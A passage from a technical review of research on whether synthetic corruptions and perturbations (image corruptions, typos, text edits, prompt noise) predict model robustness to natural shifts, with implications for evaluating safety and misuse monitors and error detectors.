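These gains are modest and rest on only 21 models. With so few, a correlation of 0.70 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.38 to 0.87. The comparison between designs is more reliable because all the designs used the same models, but another set of models might have produced smaller gains. ImageNetV2 was an exception, with the 18-corruption benchmarks averaging 0.785 while ImageNet-C and its sister benchmark ImageNet-P both reached at least 0.857. Laugros and colleagues could not explain why.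 On ImageNet-R, the new benchmarks did better, with 0.707 compared with at most 0.565 for the older two.

### Synthetic and real weather

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) studied a task closer to deployment, semantic segmentation of street scenes, in which a model assigns every pixel to a class such as road, car or pedestrian. All the models were trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs. The researchers tested them on Cityscapes images with fifteen synthetic corruptions at medium severity, and on ACDC, a set of real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow.

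They scored the models by mean intersection over union. For each class, this divides the area where the prediction and the correct label agree by the total area that either of them covers, then averages over classes. The correlations between synthetic and real scores varied widely:

| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation | Chance of ranking two models correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all fifteen | ACDC | 0.759 | 77% |
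| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 59% |

The last column is an extra calculation of the probability that the model that does better on the synthetic test also does better on the real one. This probability is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, assuming the two scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. The synthetic snow test is therefore quite useful for choosing between two models, while the brightness test is barely better than the 50 percent expected from chance.

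### Why raw scores correlate so well

The correlation of 0.759 isn't directly comparable with the 0.24 from 2020, because Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw scores and Taori and colleagues correlated effective robustness. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) help explain why this difference matters. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor classifiers to modern neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy under shift. On many datasets, the models fell almost exactly on a line once the researchers had rescaled both axes with the probit function Φ⁻¹ (the inverse of the cumulative bell curve).

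| Familiar data | Shifted data | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small images in ten classes | CIFAR-10.2, a newly gathered version | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with synthetic fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with changed brightness | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 0.984 |

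Synthetic fog has nothing to do with whatever distinguishes CIFAR-10.2 from CIFAR-10. Yet if the same models were used for both of those lines, their (stretched) scores on fog and on CIFAR-10.2 would have to correlate at 0.98 or higher, because both follow ordinary accuracy so closely. The ordinary test would have given the same ranking without any fog, but a tester could conclude from this correlation that synthetic fog is an excellent proxy for newly gathered photographs.

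The segmentation results could have a similar explanation. Suppose the synthetic and the real scores each have a correlation of c with ordinary accuracy. The correlation that remains after removing ordinary accuracy is

(0.759 − c²) / (1 − c²)

This is only 0.13 if c = 0.85, but 0.62 if c = 0.6. The raw figure of 0.759 is compatible with either value of c, so it doesn't show whether the synthetic corruptions added anything to the ordinary test.

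Laugros and colleagues used a third measure, the drop in accuracy from the standard test to the shifted one. On that measure, ImageNet-C had a correlation of at least 0.857 with ImageNetV2 and at least 0.807 with ObjectNet. Taori and colleagues had found correlations of 0.24 and −0.01 with the same two datasets for their average of corruptions. Laugros and colleagues note that comparing drops is fair only between models with similar standard accuracy, and say that theirs meet this condition. But one of their models is a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples. In the 2020 tests, a ResNet-50 also trained on adversarial examples scored 62.4 percent on ImageNet, against 76.1 percent for the plain ResNet-50. Some of the high correlations may therefore still reflect differences in standard accuracy.

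The right measure depends on the decision. Raw correlation is the relevant figure for choosing which of ten finished models will be most accurate in deployment. But deciding whether to build a synthetic test at all requires knowing what it would add to existing tests. The same applies to safety monitors. A new set of constructed attacks may correctly rank a large monitor above a small one and still fail to distinguish between two monitors of the same size.

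### When the line breaks

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why lines appear. Picture two classes of data as two round clouds of points in a space with d dimensions, and a classifier that separates them with a flat boundary. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ, and also moves the centers by an amount β in a random direction. If σ is the original width of the clouds, then with probability at least 1 − δ

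|Φ⁻¹(acc₂) − (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc₁)| ≤ (β/γσ) √(2 log(2/δ) / d)

The right side shrinks as d grows, because a random direction in a space with many dimensions is almost certain to run nearly parallel to the classifier's boundary, so it hardly affects the classifier. This leaves a line with slope α/γ. With a slope of 0.7, a classifier that scores 95 percent on familiar data would score about 87.5 percent under shift, and one that scores 80 percent would score about 72 percent.

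The classical bounds on error under shift guarantee similar accuracy only when the two distributions are close. Here, accuracy can fall sharply and still be predictable. A developer who has scored several models on both distributions can fit the line to estimate the next model's accuracy under the shift. Fitting the line requires labeled data from the shifted setting.

The result also assumes that the direction of the shift is independent of the classifier. Miller and colleagues note that the relationship can become highly nonlinear if an adversary who knows the models picks the direction. This is a serious limitation for misuse monitors because they monitor adversarial users.

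Some shifts didn't follow the pattern even without an adversary. Camelyon17 is a collection of tissue images in which models look for tumors. Models that scored 95 percent on images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 percent (chance) to 95 percent on images from a new hospital with different staining and imaging equipment. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the spread. Accuracy at the old hospitals was almost useless for choosing a model for the new one. The trend was also weaker for wildlife photographs from automatic cameras when models learned from those photographs alone (R² = 0.54) than when they had first learned from ImageNet (R² = 0.88).

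Another exception was a synthetic perturbation, independent random noise added to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 images, which gave an R² of only 0.44. R² rose to 0.93 when the researchers instead added noise with the statistical pattern of real photographs, in which neighboring pixels tend to have similar values. Their mathematical model predicts this, since in the model the linear relationship holds only if the shift preserves the overall shape of the data's variation.

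Strong spurious correlations also make performance harder to predict. They arise when an irrelevant feature, such as the background, tends to appear with a particular label in the training data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares algorithms that predict a model's accuracy on shifted data, and reports that current ones fail when the shift changes how common such combinations are. They did not fail this way on subgroups without strong spurious correlations, where the average rank correlation between predicted and actual performance was between 0.64 and 0.79. Constructed transcripts could easily contain such spurious features.

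### Resemblance and the choice of models

The studies also differ in how closely their perturbations match the natural shift. Performance on synthetic snow has a correlation of 0.867 with performance in real snow, which fits the expectation that synthetic snow would be a better predictor there than an average of noises and blurs is for ObjectNet. But a perturbation's appearance is a poor guide to how well it predicts. Agnihotri and colleagues note that the synthetic snow looks different from real snow to a human observer. Their synthetic fog has a correlation of only 0.349 with real fog, while frost, which overlays a semi-transparent picture of ice crystals, reaches 0.680. Presumably frost happens to disturb the features that these models rely on in fog, but nobody would have chosen it in advance to predict performance there.

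The correlation also depends on which models are tested. When Taori and colleagues compared robustness to corruptions with effective robustness on ImageNet-R, the correlation was 0.35 across all the nonstandard models. Among those that had received robustness training other than adversarial training, it was 0.76. Someone who had tested only that group would have reported a strong relationship.

A mixture of model families can also raise a correlation. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same research group as the weather study, found that segmentation models built on transformers (a newer type of neural network) withstood corruptions much better than those built on older convolutional networks, and were slightly more accurate on ordinary images. If transformers also do better in real bad weather, any collection containing both types will show a correlation, even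 if synthetic test scores don't separate good transformers from mediocre ones. Developers usually need that finer distinction, because they are choosing among similar candidates.

### Do testers still need field data?

Agnihotri and colleagues draw a bold conclusion from the overall correlation: "we do not need to go into the wild to capture images". They also report that a model's worst score over the fifteen corruptions correlates slightly better with its results on real shifts than its average score does. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* repeats the general claim that synthetic corruptions can be a proxy for real shifts.

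The paper's own results for individual conditions don't support so strong a claim. By the calculation above, a carmaker using the synthetic fog test to choose between two models would pick the wrong one about 39 percent of the time. Using the brightness test as a substitute for night, it would pick wrong about 41 percent of the time. Night and fog are also conditions in which a segmentation error is dangerous. The weak predictions for these two conditions don't show in the overall correlation of 0.759, because it pools them with conditions that the synthetic tests predict well.

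The researchers could tell that synthetic snow works as a test and synthetic fog doesn't only by comparing both with the real photographs in ACDC. A new task, camera or generation of models might change that pattern, and only more real images would reveal the change. In their conclusion, which is more cautious than the sentence about going into the wild, they call for refining synthetic benchmarks because some corruptions match real conditions poorly.

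A correlation between synthetic and natural scores also doesn't establish how well a model will perform under natural shifts. The weather study does support using synthetic tests more narrowly, to discard clearly weak candidates before spending money on field tests of the rest.

### Models that have seen the corruptions before

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from models trained on curated datasets such as ImageNet or Cityscapes. Recent vision models are trained on billions of web images, many of them blurry, noisy or heavily compressed. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that most of ImageNet-C is no longer a distribution shift for such models. They searched LAION, a public web dataset, and easily found images resembling those in ImageNet-C. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect only that a model was trained on similar images, so it can't be read as evidence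 of how the model would perform in unfamiliar conditions.

The replacement test set uses six distortions that rarely occur on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures or covering it with geometric shapes. On a standard measure of distance between image collections, the new set is about 70 units from LAION, while ImageNet-C is about 40 units from it. The new set also separates models better. The accuracy of nine web-trained models had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points, compared with an average of about 10 on other common tests of this kind.

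An unfamiliar, difficult test isn't necessarily predictive. The distortions are deliberately artificial, and a model that recognizes a dog under a layer of stickers might still struggle with a dog in fog. The new test would also quickly lose its value if developers trained on it. When Li and colleagues trained one large model this way, its accuracy rose from 45.2 to 80.6 percent on mosaics and from 24.6 to 67.4 percent on stickers, but fell from 99.8 to 99.2 percent on undistorted images.

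Research on how image corruptions affect vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, is less mature than the work on pure vision models, according to *VLM-RobustBench* (2026). *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports that these models are fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because their training data contained so many examples. Ordinary accuracy may also be a weaker guide to robustness for these models than it was for ImageNet classifiers. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a study with 14 corruptions and seven benchmarks in which accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated. If that holds more widely, a synthetic test of these models would measure something that the ordinary test doesn't, but it might not matter under natural shift.

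Accuracy alone can be a misleading measure of robustness. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models on multiple-choice questions under 19 corruptions and found that mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy. Some of the gains came from unstable switches from wrong answers to right ones. If corruption turned 6 right answers in 100 questions into wrong ones and 8 wrong answers into right ones, accuracy would rise by 2 points, and a tester who looked only at accuracy would call the model robust even though 14 of its answers had changed.

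Some newer work tests the same method under both kinds of shift. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) presents a way for CLIP to adapt to incoming images without labels, and tests it on synthetic corruptions and four natural ImageNet variants. On the natural variants, it beat the strongest competing method by 0.7 points on ImageNetV2, 0.8 on ImageNet-A, 1.1 on ImageNet-R and 1.7 on ImageNet-Sketch. This is encouraging for the method, but one success can't establish how often methods that do well on corruptions also do well on natural images. The 2020 correlations can't establish this for today's models either, because they come from classifiers built for ImageNet, most of which were not trained on the many blurry photographs found on the web.

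## Training on synthetic perturbations and testing on natural ones

To test whether training on synthetic perturbations improves a model's performance on natural data, researchers can train the same model twice, once on ordinary data and once with synthetic perturbations added, and test both versions on natural data. Apart from random variation between training runs, the perturbations must have caused any difference. This is better evidence of gain prediction than a correlation across finished models, because those models differ in architecture, size and training data, and any of these could raise both the synthetic and natural scores. In these experiments, anywhere from none to most of the synthetic gain carried over to natural data.

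### Scrambled words and real misspellings

*Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) describes an early experiment of this kind, which used TED talks in French, German and Czech with English translations. The researchers corrupted the source text in four synthetic ways: swapping two letters in a word, shuffling all its letters except the first and last, shuffling all of them, or replacing one letter with its neighbor on the keyboard. They also collected real misspellings from Wikipedia edits and language learners' essays, and replaced every word in the talks that had a recorded misspelling. This changed about 40 percent of the words in the German test set.

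They scored the results with BLEU, which measures how closely a machine's output matches a human translation of the same text. It finds the share of the output's single words that also appear in the human version, and does the same for runs of two, three and four words. If p₁ to p₄ are these shares, then

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where B is 1 unless the output is shorter than the human version, in which case it is a penalty below 1. A perfect match scores 100, but even good translations score far lower because there are many ways to translate a sentence. The main German model scored 34.79 on clean text and 14.02 on text with natural errors.

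Belinkov and Bisk then trained the model on corrupted text, fully scrambling the letters within words in some sentences and inserting keyboard typos in others. The table shows how many BLEU points it gained over the model trained on clean text.

| Source language | Gain on scrambled words | Gain on keyboard typos | Gain on natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 37.4 | 30.0 | 1.3 |
| German | 30.6 | 24.8 | 1.6 |
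| Czech | 19.1 | 12.4 | −1.5 |

The German model's score on scrambled words rose from 1.02 to 31.58, nearly its score on clean text. Only about 5 percent of that gain carried over to natural errors, and in Czech the score on natural errors fell. A developer who tested only on scrambled words and keyboard typos would have thought the model's trouble with misspellings was nearly solved.

Training on natural errors worked far better, bringing the German score on them to 34.59. But the training and test errors came from the same list, which for German covered only 1,344 words, with an average of 2.5 misspellings each. The model had probably seen most of the test misspellings in training, so its score on new ones would likely be lower. Training on natural errors also lowered its score on clean text by nine points. A model trained on a mixture of scrambled words, keyboard typos and natural errors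 did better overall, scoring about 31 on both clean text and natural errors.

To find out why synthetic training had failed, Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the natural German errors by hand. They attributed 34 percent to phonetic spelling, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32 percent to omitted letters, such as "erfaren" for "erfahren". The rest included wrong verb forms, swapped letters and inserted letters. With so few examples, either percentage could easily be off by 15 points. Still, none of the four kinds of synthetic noise imitated phonetic spelling or omitted letters, the two most common types of natural error.

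### A better recipe for noise

Two years later, *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues at Facebook, 2019) reported a much larger gain from changing the noise. The team used the same collection of talks and the same kind of natural errors, which they kept out of training. They left each word unchanged with a probability of 60 percent and made each of four changes with a probability of 10 percent: deleting a random letter, inserting one, substituting one or swapping two neighboring letters. They also generated new corruptions for each pass through the training text.

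| German words misspelled in the test | BLEU after clean training | BLEU after synthetic noise | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.20 | 33.53 | −0.67 |
| 2.4% | 32.73 | 32.95 | 0.22 |
| 9.7% | 27.93 | 31.32 | 3.39 |
| 39.4% | 12.49 | 23.34 | 10.85 |

At the highest error rate, with four words in ten misspelled, training on synthetic errors recovered half of the points the German model had lost to misspellings. It recovered 28 percent in French and 21 percent in Czech. Few real documents contain that many misspellings. With 2.4 percent of words misspelled, the gain was only 0.22 points, less than the change on clean text. How much the training helps therefore depends on how common the errors are in deployment.

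Karpukhin and colleagues also measured what each kind of noise contributed. They trained some German models with only one kind and others with all but one, then tested them at the highest error rate.

| Kind of noise | Gain when used alone | Loss when removed from the full mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 4.90 | 8.38 |
| Insertion | 2.51 | 4.53 |
| Substitution | −0.50 | 3.11 |
| Swap | 1.55 | 0.27 |

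Without deletions, the score falls from 23.34 to 14.96, close to the 15.59 that Belinkov and Bisk's model reached after training on scrambled words and keyboard typos. The two teams used different architectures and amounts of noise, so their scores aren't strictly comparable, but the lack of deletions in Belinkov and Bisk's training could explain much of the difference. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that deletions and insertions help because they change the distances between letters, which teaches the model not to rely on exact positions. A simpler explanation, which could also be true, is that people often leave letters out, as the hand analysis of German errors found.

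Perturbations are hard to judge one at a time. Training on substitution alone slightly lowered the score on natural errors, but removing substitution from the full mixture lowered it by three points. A team that tested each perturbation separately and kept only the helpful ones would have dropped substitution and trained a worse model. Part of the reason may be the total amount of noise, since the models trained on a single kind saw only a quarter as much as those trained on the full mixture.

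### From misspellings to Reddit

These tests of natural errors are partly synthetic, because researchers took misspellings that people had really made and inserted them into clean transcripts at a chosen rate. Karpukhin and colleagues also tested their models on unedited Reddit posts, where the training made almost no difference. The English-to-French score fell from 21.1 to 20.6, and the French-to-English score rose from 23.6 to 24.1.

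The team gives a plausible reason for this result. Reddit posts contain new words and names, foreign terms, unusual grammar and emoticons, but not especially many spelling mistakes. Some unusual spellings, such as the French "catho" for "catholique", are also too far from the standard form for mild noise to imitate. The team regards the result as preliminary because they didn't try many kinds of noise.

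The Reddit result is a warning for developers of misuse monitors. A team could insert real typing mistakes into known attack requests and improve its monitor's score on the resulting test. But if attackers in deployment differ from the training data mostly in their vocabulary or in how they divide up a task, the improvement would do little to catch them, even though the typing mistakes were real.

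### Edits to Wikipedia articles

In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) later used larger natural changes than single misspellings. They started with reading comprehension tests, in which a model answers questions about a Wikipedia passage, and replaced each passage with another version from the article's edit history, as long as the answers still appeared in it. Some editors had corrected the grammar or added facts, and others had vandalized the article. The study covered nine datasets and 42 models.

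On SQuAD, a widely used and fairly easy dataset, the edits had little effect on BERT and similar models, which mark the answer in the passage. Every model's overall F1 score, which measures the word overlap between its answers and the correct ones, fell by at most about 1.5 percent of its original value. The scores of most of the larger language models tested on the full edited sets also changed by less than 1.5 percent.

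The drops were larger on harder datasets. Across 13 language models, the share of responses containing the correct answer fell by an average of 3.9 percent on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and by 22.2 percent on DROP, which often requires counting or arithmetic. Flawed questions may explain some of these drops. People could still answer 86 percent of the 210 edited SQuAD examples that had misled a model. But the researchers report no such check for DROP, where changing a number in the passage could change the correct answer.

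Wu and colleagues also built two challenge sets from questions that at least one of the BERT-like models answered correctly with one version of the passage and wrongly with another. On these sets, OpenAI's GPT-4o lost 7.8 and 6.2 percent of its score, and Falcon-7B, a small open model, lost 28.3 percent on one of them. Because the questions were selected this way, the drops are larger than ordinary edits would cause. The researchers also chose which version to call the original based on which choice produced more failures.

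They then retrained six of the BERT-like models with about 5,000 naturally edited passages added to the training data. F1 on the edited passages rose in 10 of 12 comparisons, by 1.3 to 4.5 points, and fell by almost three points in the other two. The smallest model, DistilBERT, seemed to benefit most on the SQuAD 1.1 challenge set:

| DistilBERT | F1 on original passages | F1 on edited passages | Gap |
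|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 70.5 | 47.6 | 22.9 |
| After retraining | 63.4 | 51.9 | 11.6 |

The gap between scores on the original and perturbed passages halved, but about 60 percent of the narrowing came from a lower score on the original passages. Measuring robustness only by the gap would therefore greatly overstate the benefit.

Wu and colleagues also retrained models on synthetic edits, using 13 methods that ranged from random letter changes to deleted words and substituted synonyms. This training also improved performance on natural edits, in some cases more than training on natural edits did. They note that this differs from Belinkov and Bisk's result in translation. Synthetic noise may help here, even without resembling real edits, by discouraging the model from relying on exact wording.

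This finding is weaker than it looks, because the researchers chose the challenge questions using the original versions of the same models. A retrained model would make somewhat different mistakes even if it had learned nothing from the added edits. It would therefore tend to score higher on the edited passages and lower on the original ones, as DistilBERT did. Retraining the models on unedited text with a new random seed would show how much of the gain comes from this effect, but the paper compares the retrained models only with the originals. The SQuAD 1.1 challenge set also has only 234 questions, so the best of 13 methods could by chance beat natural edits by a point or two.

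### Retraining image classifiers

Results from training experiments with image classifiers vary just as much. Taori and colleagues measured the effective robustness of many models that other researchers had trained on altered images. One of the most successful methods combined DeepAugment and AugMix. DeepAugment passes training images through a neural network with deliberately distorted internal calculations, and AugMix blends several randomly altered copies of an image.

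A model trained with both had an effective robustness of 13.2 points on the synthetic corruptions of ImageNet-C and 11.2 points on the paintings and sculptures of ImageNet-R, so most of the synthetic gain carried over to artistic renditions. The method provided no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. The results may differ because distorted images and paintings both change the texture of objects while preserving their shape, whereas the new photographs in ImageNetV2 don't change texture. A single synthetic score could not have predicted both results.

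Training on some simple corruptions also helped on one natural shift. The table compares several training methods by their effective robustness and by the change in accuracy under shift relative to the same model without the special training.

| Training method | Natural test | Effective robustness | Change in accuracy under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | YTBB-Robust, single frames | 5.4 | +6.3 |
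| Noise, contrast, motion blur and JPEG | YTBB-Robust, single frames | 4.8 | +5.0 |
| Grayscale images | YTBB-Robust, single frames | 6.9 | +1.8 |
| Adversarial training, average of ResNet-50 models | ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst of neighboring frames | 4.3 | −8.5 |
| Adversarial training with feature denoising | ImageNet-R | 22.7 | +5.7 |

Training on JPEG-compressed images may help on YTBB-Robust because its frames come from compressed online videos, though Taori and colleagues do not establish the cause. They did not find a consistent benefit on other natural shifts.

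Adversarial training uses images altered by adversarial attacks. The adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on the stricter ImageNet-Vid-Robust test. But the ResNet-50 models among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than an ordinary ResNet-50, so a developer would have been better off with the ordinary model. They scored well on effective robustness only because their ordinary accuracy had fallen too, which lowered the accuracy expected of them under shift. If the ordinary ResNet-50 had an effective robustness of about zero, that expected accuracy fell by about 12.8 points, and the adversarially trained models exceeded it by only 4.3.

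Feature denoising adds components that filter out noise inside the network. One model that combined it with adversarial training did better on ImageNet-R, gaining in both effective robustness and accuracy. Adversarial training can therefore help with one natural shift and hurt with another.

### When a correlation doesn't produce a gain

Among the individual corruptions, changes in brightness and color saturation had the highest correlations with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. But Taori and colleagues found that models trained on either corruption, or on Gaussian or defocus blur, had no significant positive effective robustness on the newly collected photographs and single video frames.

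Earlier researchers had found correlations near 0.95 between a model's robustness to color changes and its consistency across video frames. Taori and colleagues also examined a model trained on saturated images. Saturation reduced its accuracy by only 1 percent, compared with 12 percent for an ordinary model, but it lost almost as much accuracy across video frames as the ordinary model did (18 percent versus 19 percent).

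Ordinary accuracy can explain the difference. Models with higher ordinary accuracy tend to score higher on both saturated images and video frames, whereas training on saturated images raises only the score on those images. Taori and colleagues also suggest that differences in how researchers prepared the video data contributed to the high correlation.

The same could happen with safety monitors. Suppose monitors that handle misspelled attacks well also catch more real attacks, because a more capable underlying model improves both abilities. Training a weak monitor on misspelled attacks would then improve its test score without giving it the stronger model's ability to infer what users want.

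Training on much larger and more varied datasets was the only approach in the 2020 study that improved effective robustness on several natural shifts, and it did not do so reliably. One model trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points on ImageNetV2, while another trained on images from the same collection had 1.1 points.

### Typos in prompts for newer language models

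Recent benchmarks apply similar perturbations to prompts for large language models. This matters for monitoring because a prompted judge is also a large language model, and a typo or stray character in a transcript might change its verdict. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in popular benchmarks with typos, split words, extra spaces, stray quotation marks, added personas and paraphrases. It tested two commercial models from 2025 and six open models.

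On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most damaging change to individual words lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5. Padding the prompt with characters such as quotation marks or line breaks lowered the accuracy of the small Llama 3.1 8B model by 21.6 points. Combining two perturbations could do much more harm, reducing one small model's accuracy by up to about 45 percent. Paraphrases by another language model did little harm, but they may have made some questions easier by standardizing the wording.

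A single perturbation also changed the ranking of the six open models in 63 percent of cases. This includes small changes, such as two closely matched models trading places, which would leave a rank correlation of 0.94 between the old and new rankings. Without worked examples in the prompt, the average correlation was between 0.87 and 0.91 for mild perturbations such as split words, but only 0.63 to 0.67 for quotation marks and line breaks. If judges used as monitors are equally sensitive, testing them on tidy transcripts could lead to choosing the wrong judge for messy traffic.

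A second benchmark combined typos with grammar and word choices meant to resemble those of people writing English as a second language. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and three other models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-5.2 correctly answered 96.8 percent of the original questions, 91.0 percent of those with severe typos, 71.7 percent of those rewritten in a style modeled on Arabic speakers, and 64.6 percent of those with both changes.

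Some of these rewritten questions no longer asked the same thing. Members of the research team compared a sample with the originals and judged that only 60 to 73 percent, depending on the style, kept both the meaning and the key information. For typos, the figure fell from 88 percent at the mildest level to 63 percent at the most severe. Questions whose meaning or key information had changed could therefore account for much of GPT-5.2's drop. Romanou and colleagues report that 99.8 percent of the altered prompts they checked kept all the crucial information, but they relied mostly on a language model to judge this, adding human experts for the riskiest changes.

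A perturbation can preserve a question's meaning and still be unrealistic. People rarely put random quotation marks around a question, and their typing mistakes depend on their language, their device and how rushed they are. Romanou and colleagues cite the mistakes in real users' queries as a reason for their benchmark, but their main experiments measure only altered benchmark questions. Liu and colleagues say that their inputs don't represent natural user writing. Neither team tested whether training models on its perturbations improves how they handle real prompts, so these benchmarks identify possible weaknesses but don't show whether fixing them would help users.

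Researchers could test this by taking prompts that people had typed and writing a clean version of each. They would compare the model's loss on the real mistakes and on synthetic ones, before and after training it on the synthetic ones. Liu and colleagues recommend a step in this direction, extending their tests to natural prompts collected with users' consent.

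## Detectors of image classifier errors under both kinds of shift

A monitor that flags an image classifier's mistakes is more like a safety monitor than the classifier is. Researchers often test these error detectors on synthetic corruptions. Shin and Kim (2026) report the fullest results on both kinds of shift in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, which scores 20 detectors on five classifiers. In their data, corruption tests separate good detectors from bad ones but seldom identify the best.

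### Unfamiliar images and wrong predictions

A detector of unfamiliar images can flag correct classifications and miss errors, since a classifier may recognize the dog in a blurred photograph but mistake a husky for a wolf in a sharp one. The invented counts below show how much detecting unfamiliar images can differ from detecting errors.

| | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
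| Ordinary images | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Blurred images | 160 | 40 | 200 |

A monitor that flags all the blurred images and no others detects unfamiliar input perfectly. But it catches only 40 of the 80 errors and flags 160 of the 920 correct predictions, a false positive rate of 17 percent.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2023) found in experiments that comparing monitors on unfamiliar input doesn't show which one detects errors best.

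*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) tested a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training classes. On a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the detector identified images from classes the classifier had never learned with an AUC of 0.943, compared with 0.919 for the classifier's own confidence. In another test, a classifier was trained on broader categories and then shown new kinds of object within each. The detector's AUC for identifying this classifier's errors was 0.576, barely better than chance, compared with 0.818 for confidence.

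### How the detectors work

The simplest detector uses the highest class probability. The classifier turns an image into a list of numbers, its feature vector, and computes from this a score z for each class. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

p(class c) = exp(z_c) / sum of exp(z) over all classes

The detector flags the image if the largest probability is below a threshold. With three classes and scores of 4, 2 and 1, the largest probability is 0.84. With scores of 2.2, 2 and 1, it is 0.47, so the second prediction is more suspect. The method takes almost no computation, but it misses errors that the classifier makes confidently. Rounding can also make it less accurate. Jaeger and colleagues found that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounded many high probabilities to exactly 1, so the detector could not rank those predictions. For one classifier, this lowered the AUC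 from 0.949 to 0.859.

A second approach measures distance in feature space. The highest probability is a single number, so most small changes to the feature vector barely affect it. A detector that reads the features directly may therefore pick up evidence that the probability leaves out. Shin and Kim's own detector, CANARY, combines the two:

1. It stores the feature vectors of the training images that the classifier labeled correctly.
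2. It finds the 512 directions in which these vectors vary most and removes them, leaving a residual for each image.
3. When the classifier labels a new image as a dog, CANARY measures the distance from the image's residual to the 100th nearest residual among the stored dogs.
4. It computes s_r, the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance, and s_m, a similar percentile for the highest probability.
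5. It combines them as w ln(s_m) + (1 − w) ln(s_r), where a lower result means a more suspicious prediction.

The researchers tuned the weight w on ordinary images, and it was between 0.70 and 0.95 for the five classifiers. With w = 0.8, an image with s_m = 0.5 scores −0.69 if s_r is also 0.5, but −1.34 if s_r is 0.02.

The third approach checks whether several models agree. A developer can train the same network several times from different random starting points and flag images on which the copies disagree. Monte Carlo dropout approximates this with only one network, which takes less compute. Jaeger and colleagues ran each image through the network 50 times, randomly switching off some of its units each time. They then either averaged the 50 sets of probabilities and took the highest, or measured how much the runs disagreed.

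### Benchmarks from 2021 and 2022

Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) used mostly synthetic shifts in an early benchmark, *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*. They built 79 test sets from traffic signs and CIFAR-10 images, using snow, fog, rotation and other transformations, as well as adversarial attacks. The only natural images came from other datasets, such as Belgian signs shown to a classifier trained on German ones, and tested whether monitors detected new classes. No test set contained natural shifts in images of classes that the classifier was trained on.

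Three monitors were scored with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a monitor that is always right, 0 for random guessing and −1 for one that is always wrong. One monitor tries to reconstruct each image and flags those it reconstructs badly. When detecting altered traffic signs, it scored 0.81 in heavy synthetic snow and −0.28 in heavy synthetic fog. On CIFAR-10 it did better in fog (0.47) than in snow (−0.01). Its performance on one synthetic corruption therefore didn't even predict its performance on another. A second monitor flagged every image in several tests, which gave it perfect recall and a false positive rate of 100 percent.

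Jaeger and colleagues tested monitors on both synthetic corruptions and natural shifts, but used different datasets for each. The corrupted images came from CIFAR, and the natural shifts included wildlife photographs from new cameras and Camelyon17 tissue images from a new hospital. Their main metric was the classifier's error rate on the predictions the monitor accepts, averaged over all thresholds. No method beat the highest class probability across the whole range of shifts.

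They did not calculate how well the corruption results predicted the natural ones, but their published rankings of 12 methods for convolutional networks make this possible. The rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones) with the new wildlife cameras was 0.61 for corrupted CIFAR-10 and 0.67 for corrupted CIFAR-100. With the new hospital, both correlations were about −0.1. ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to estimate the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class, came seventh on corrupted CIFAR-10, first at the new hospital and last on the new cameras.

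The mismatch may not be due to corruption, since the classifiers and subjects also differed. Even a test on real images from the familiar hospitals would have misled a developer, because the method that did best on those images came tenth of 12 at the new hospital.

### The same classifiers on corruptions and natural images

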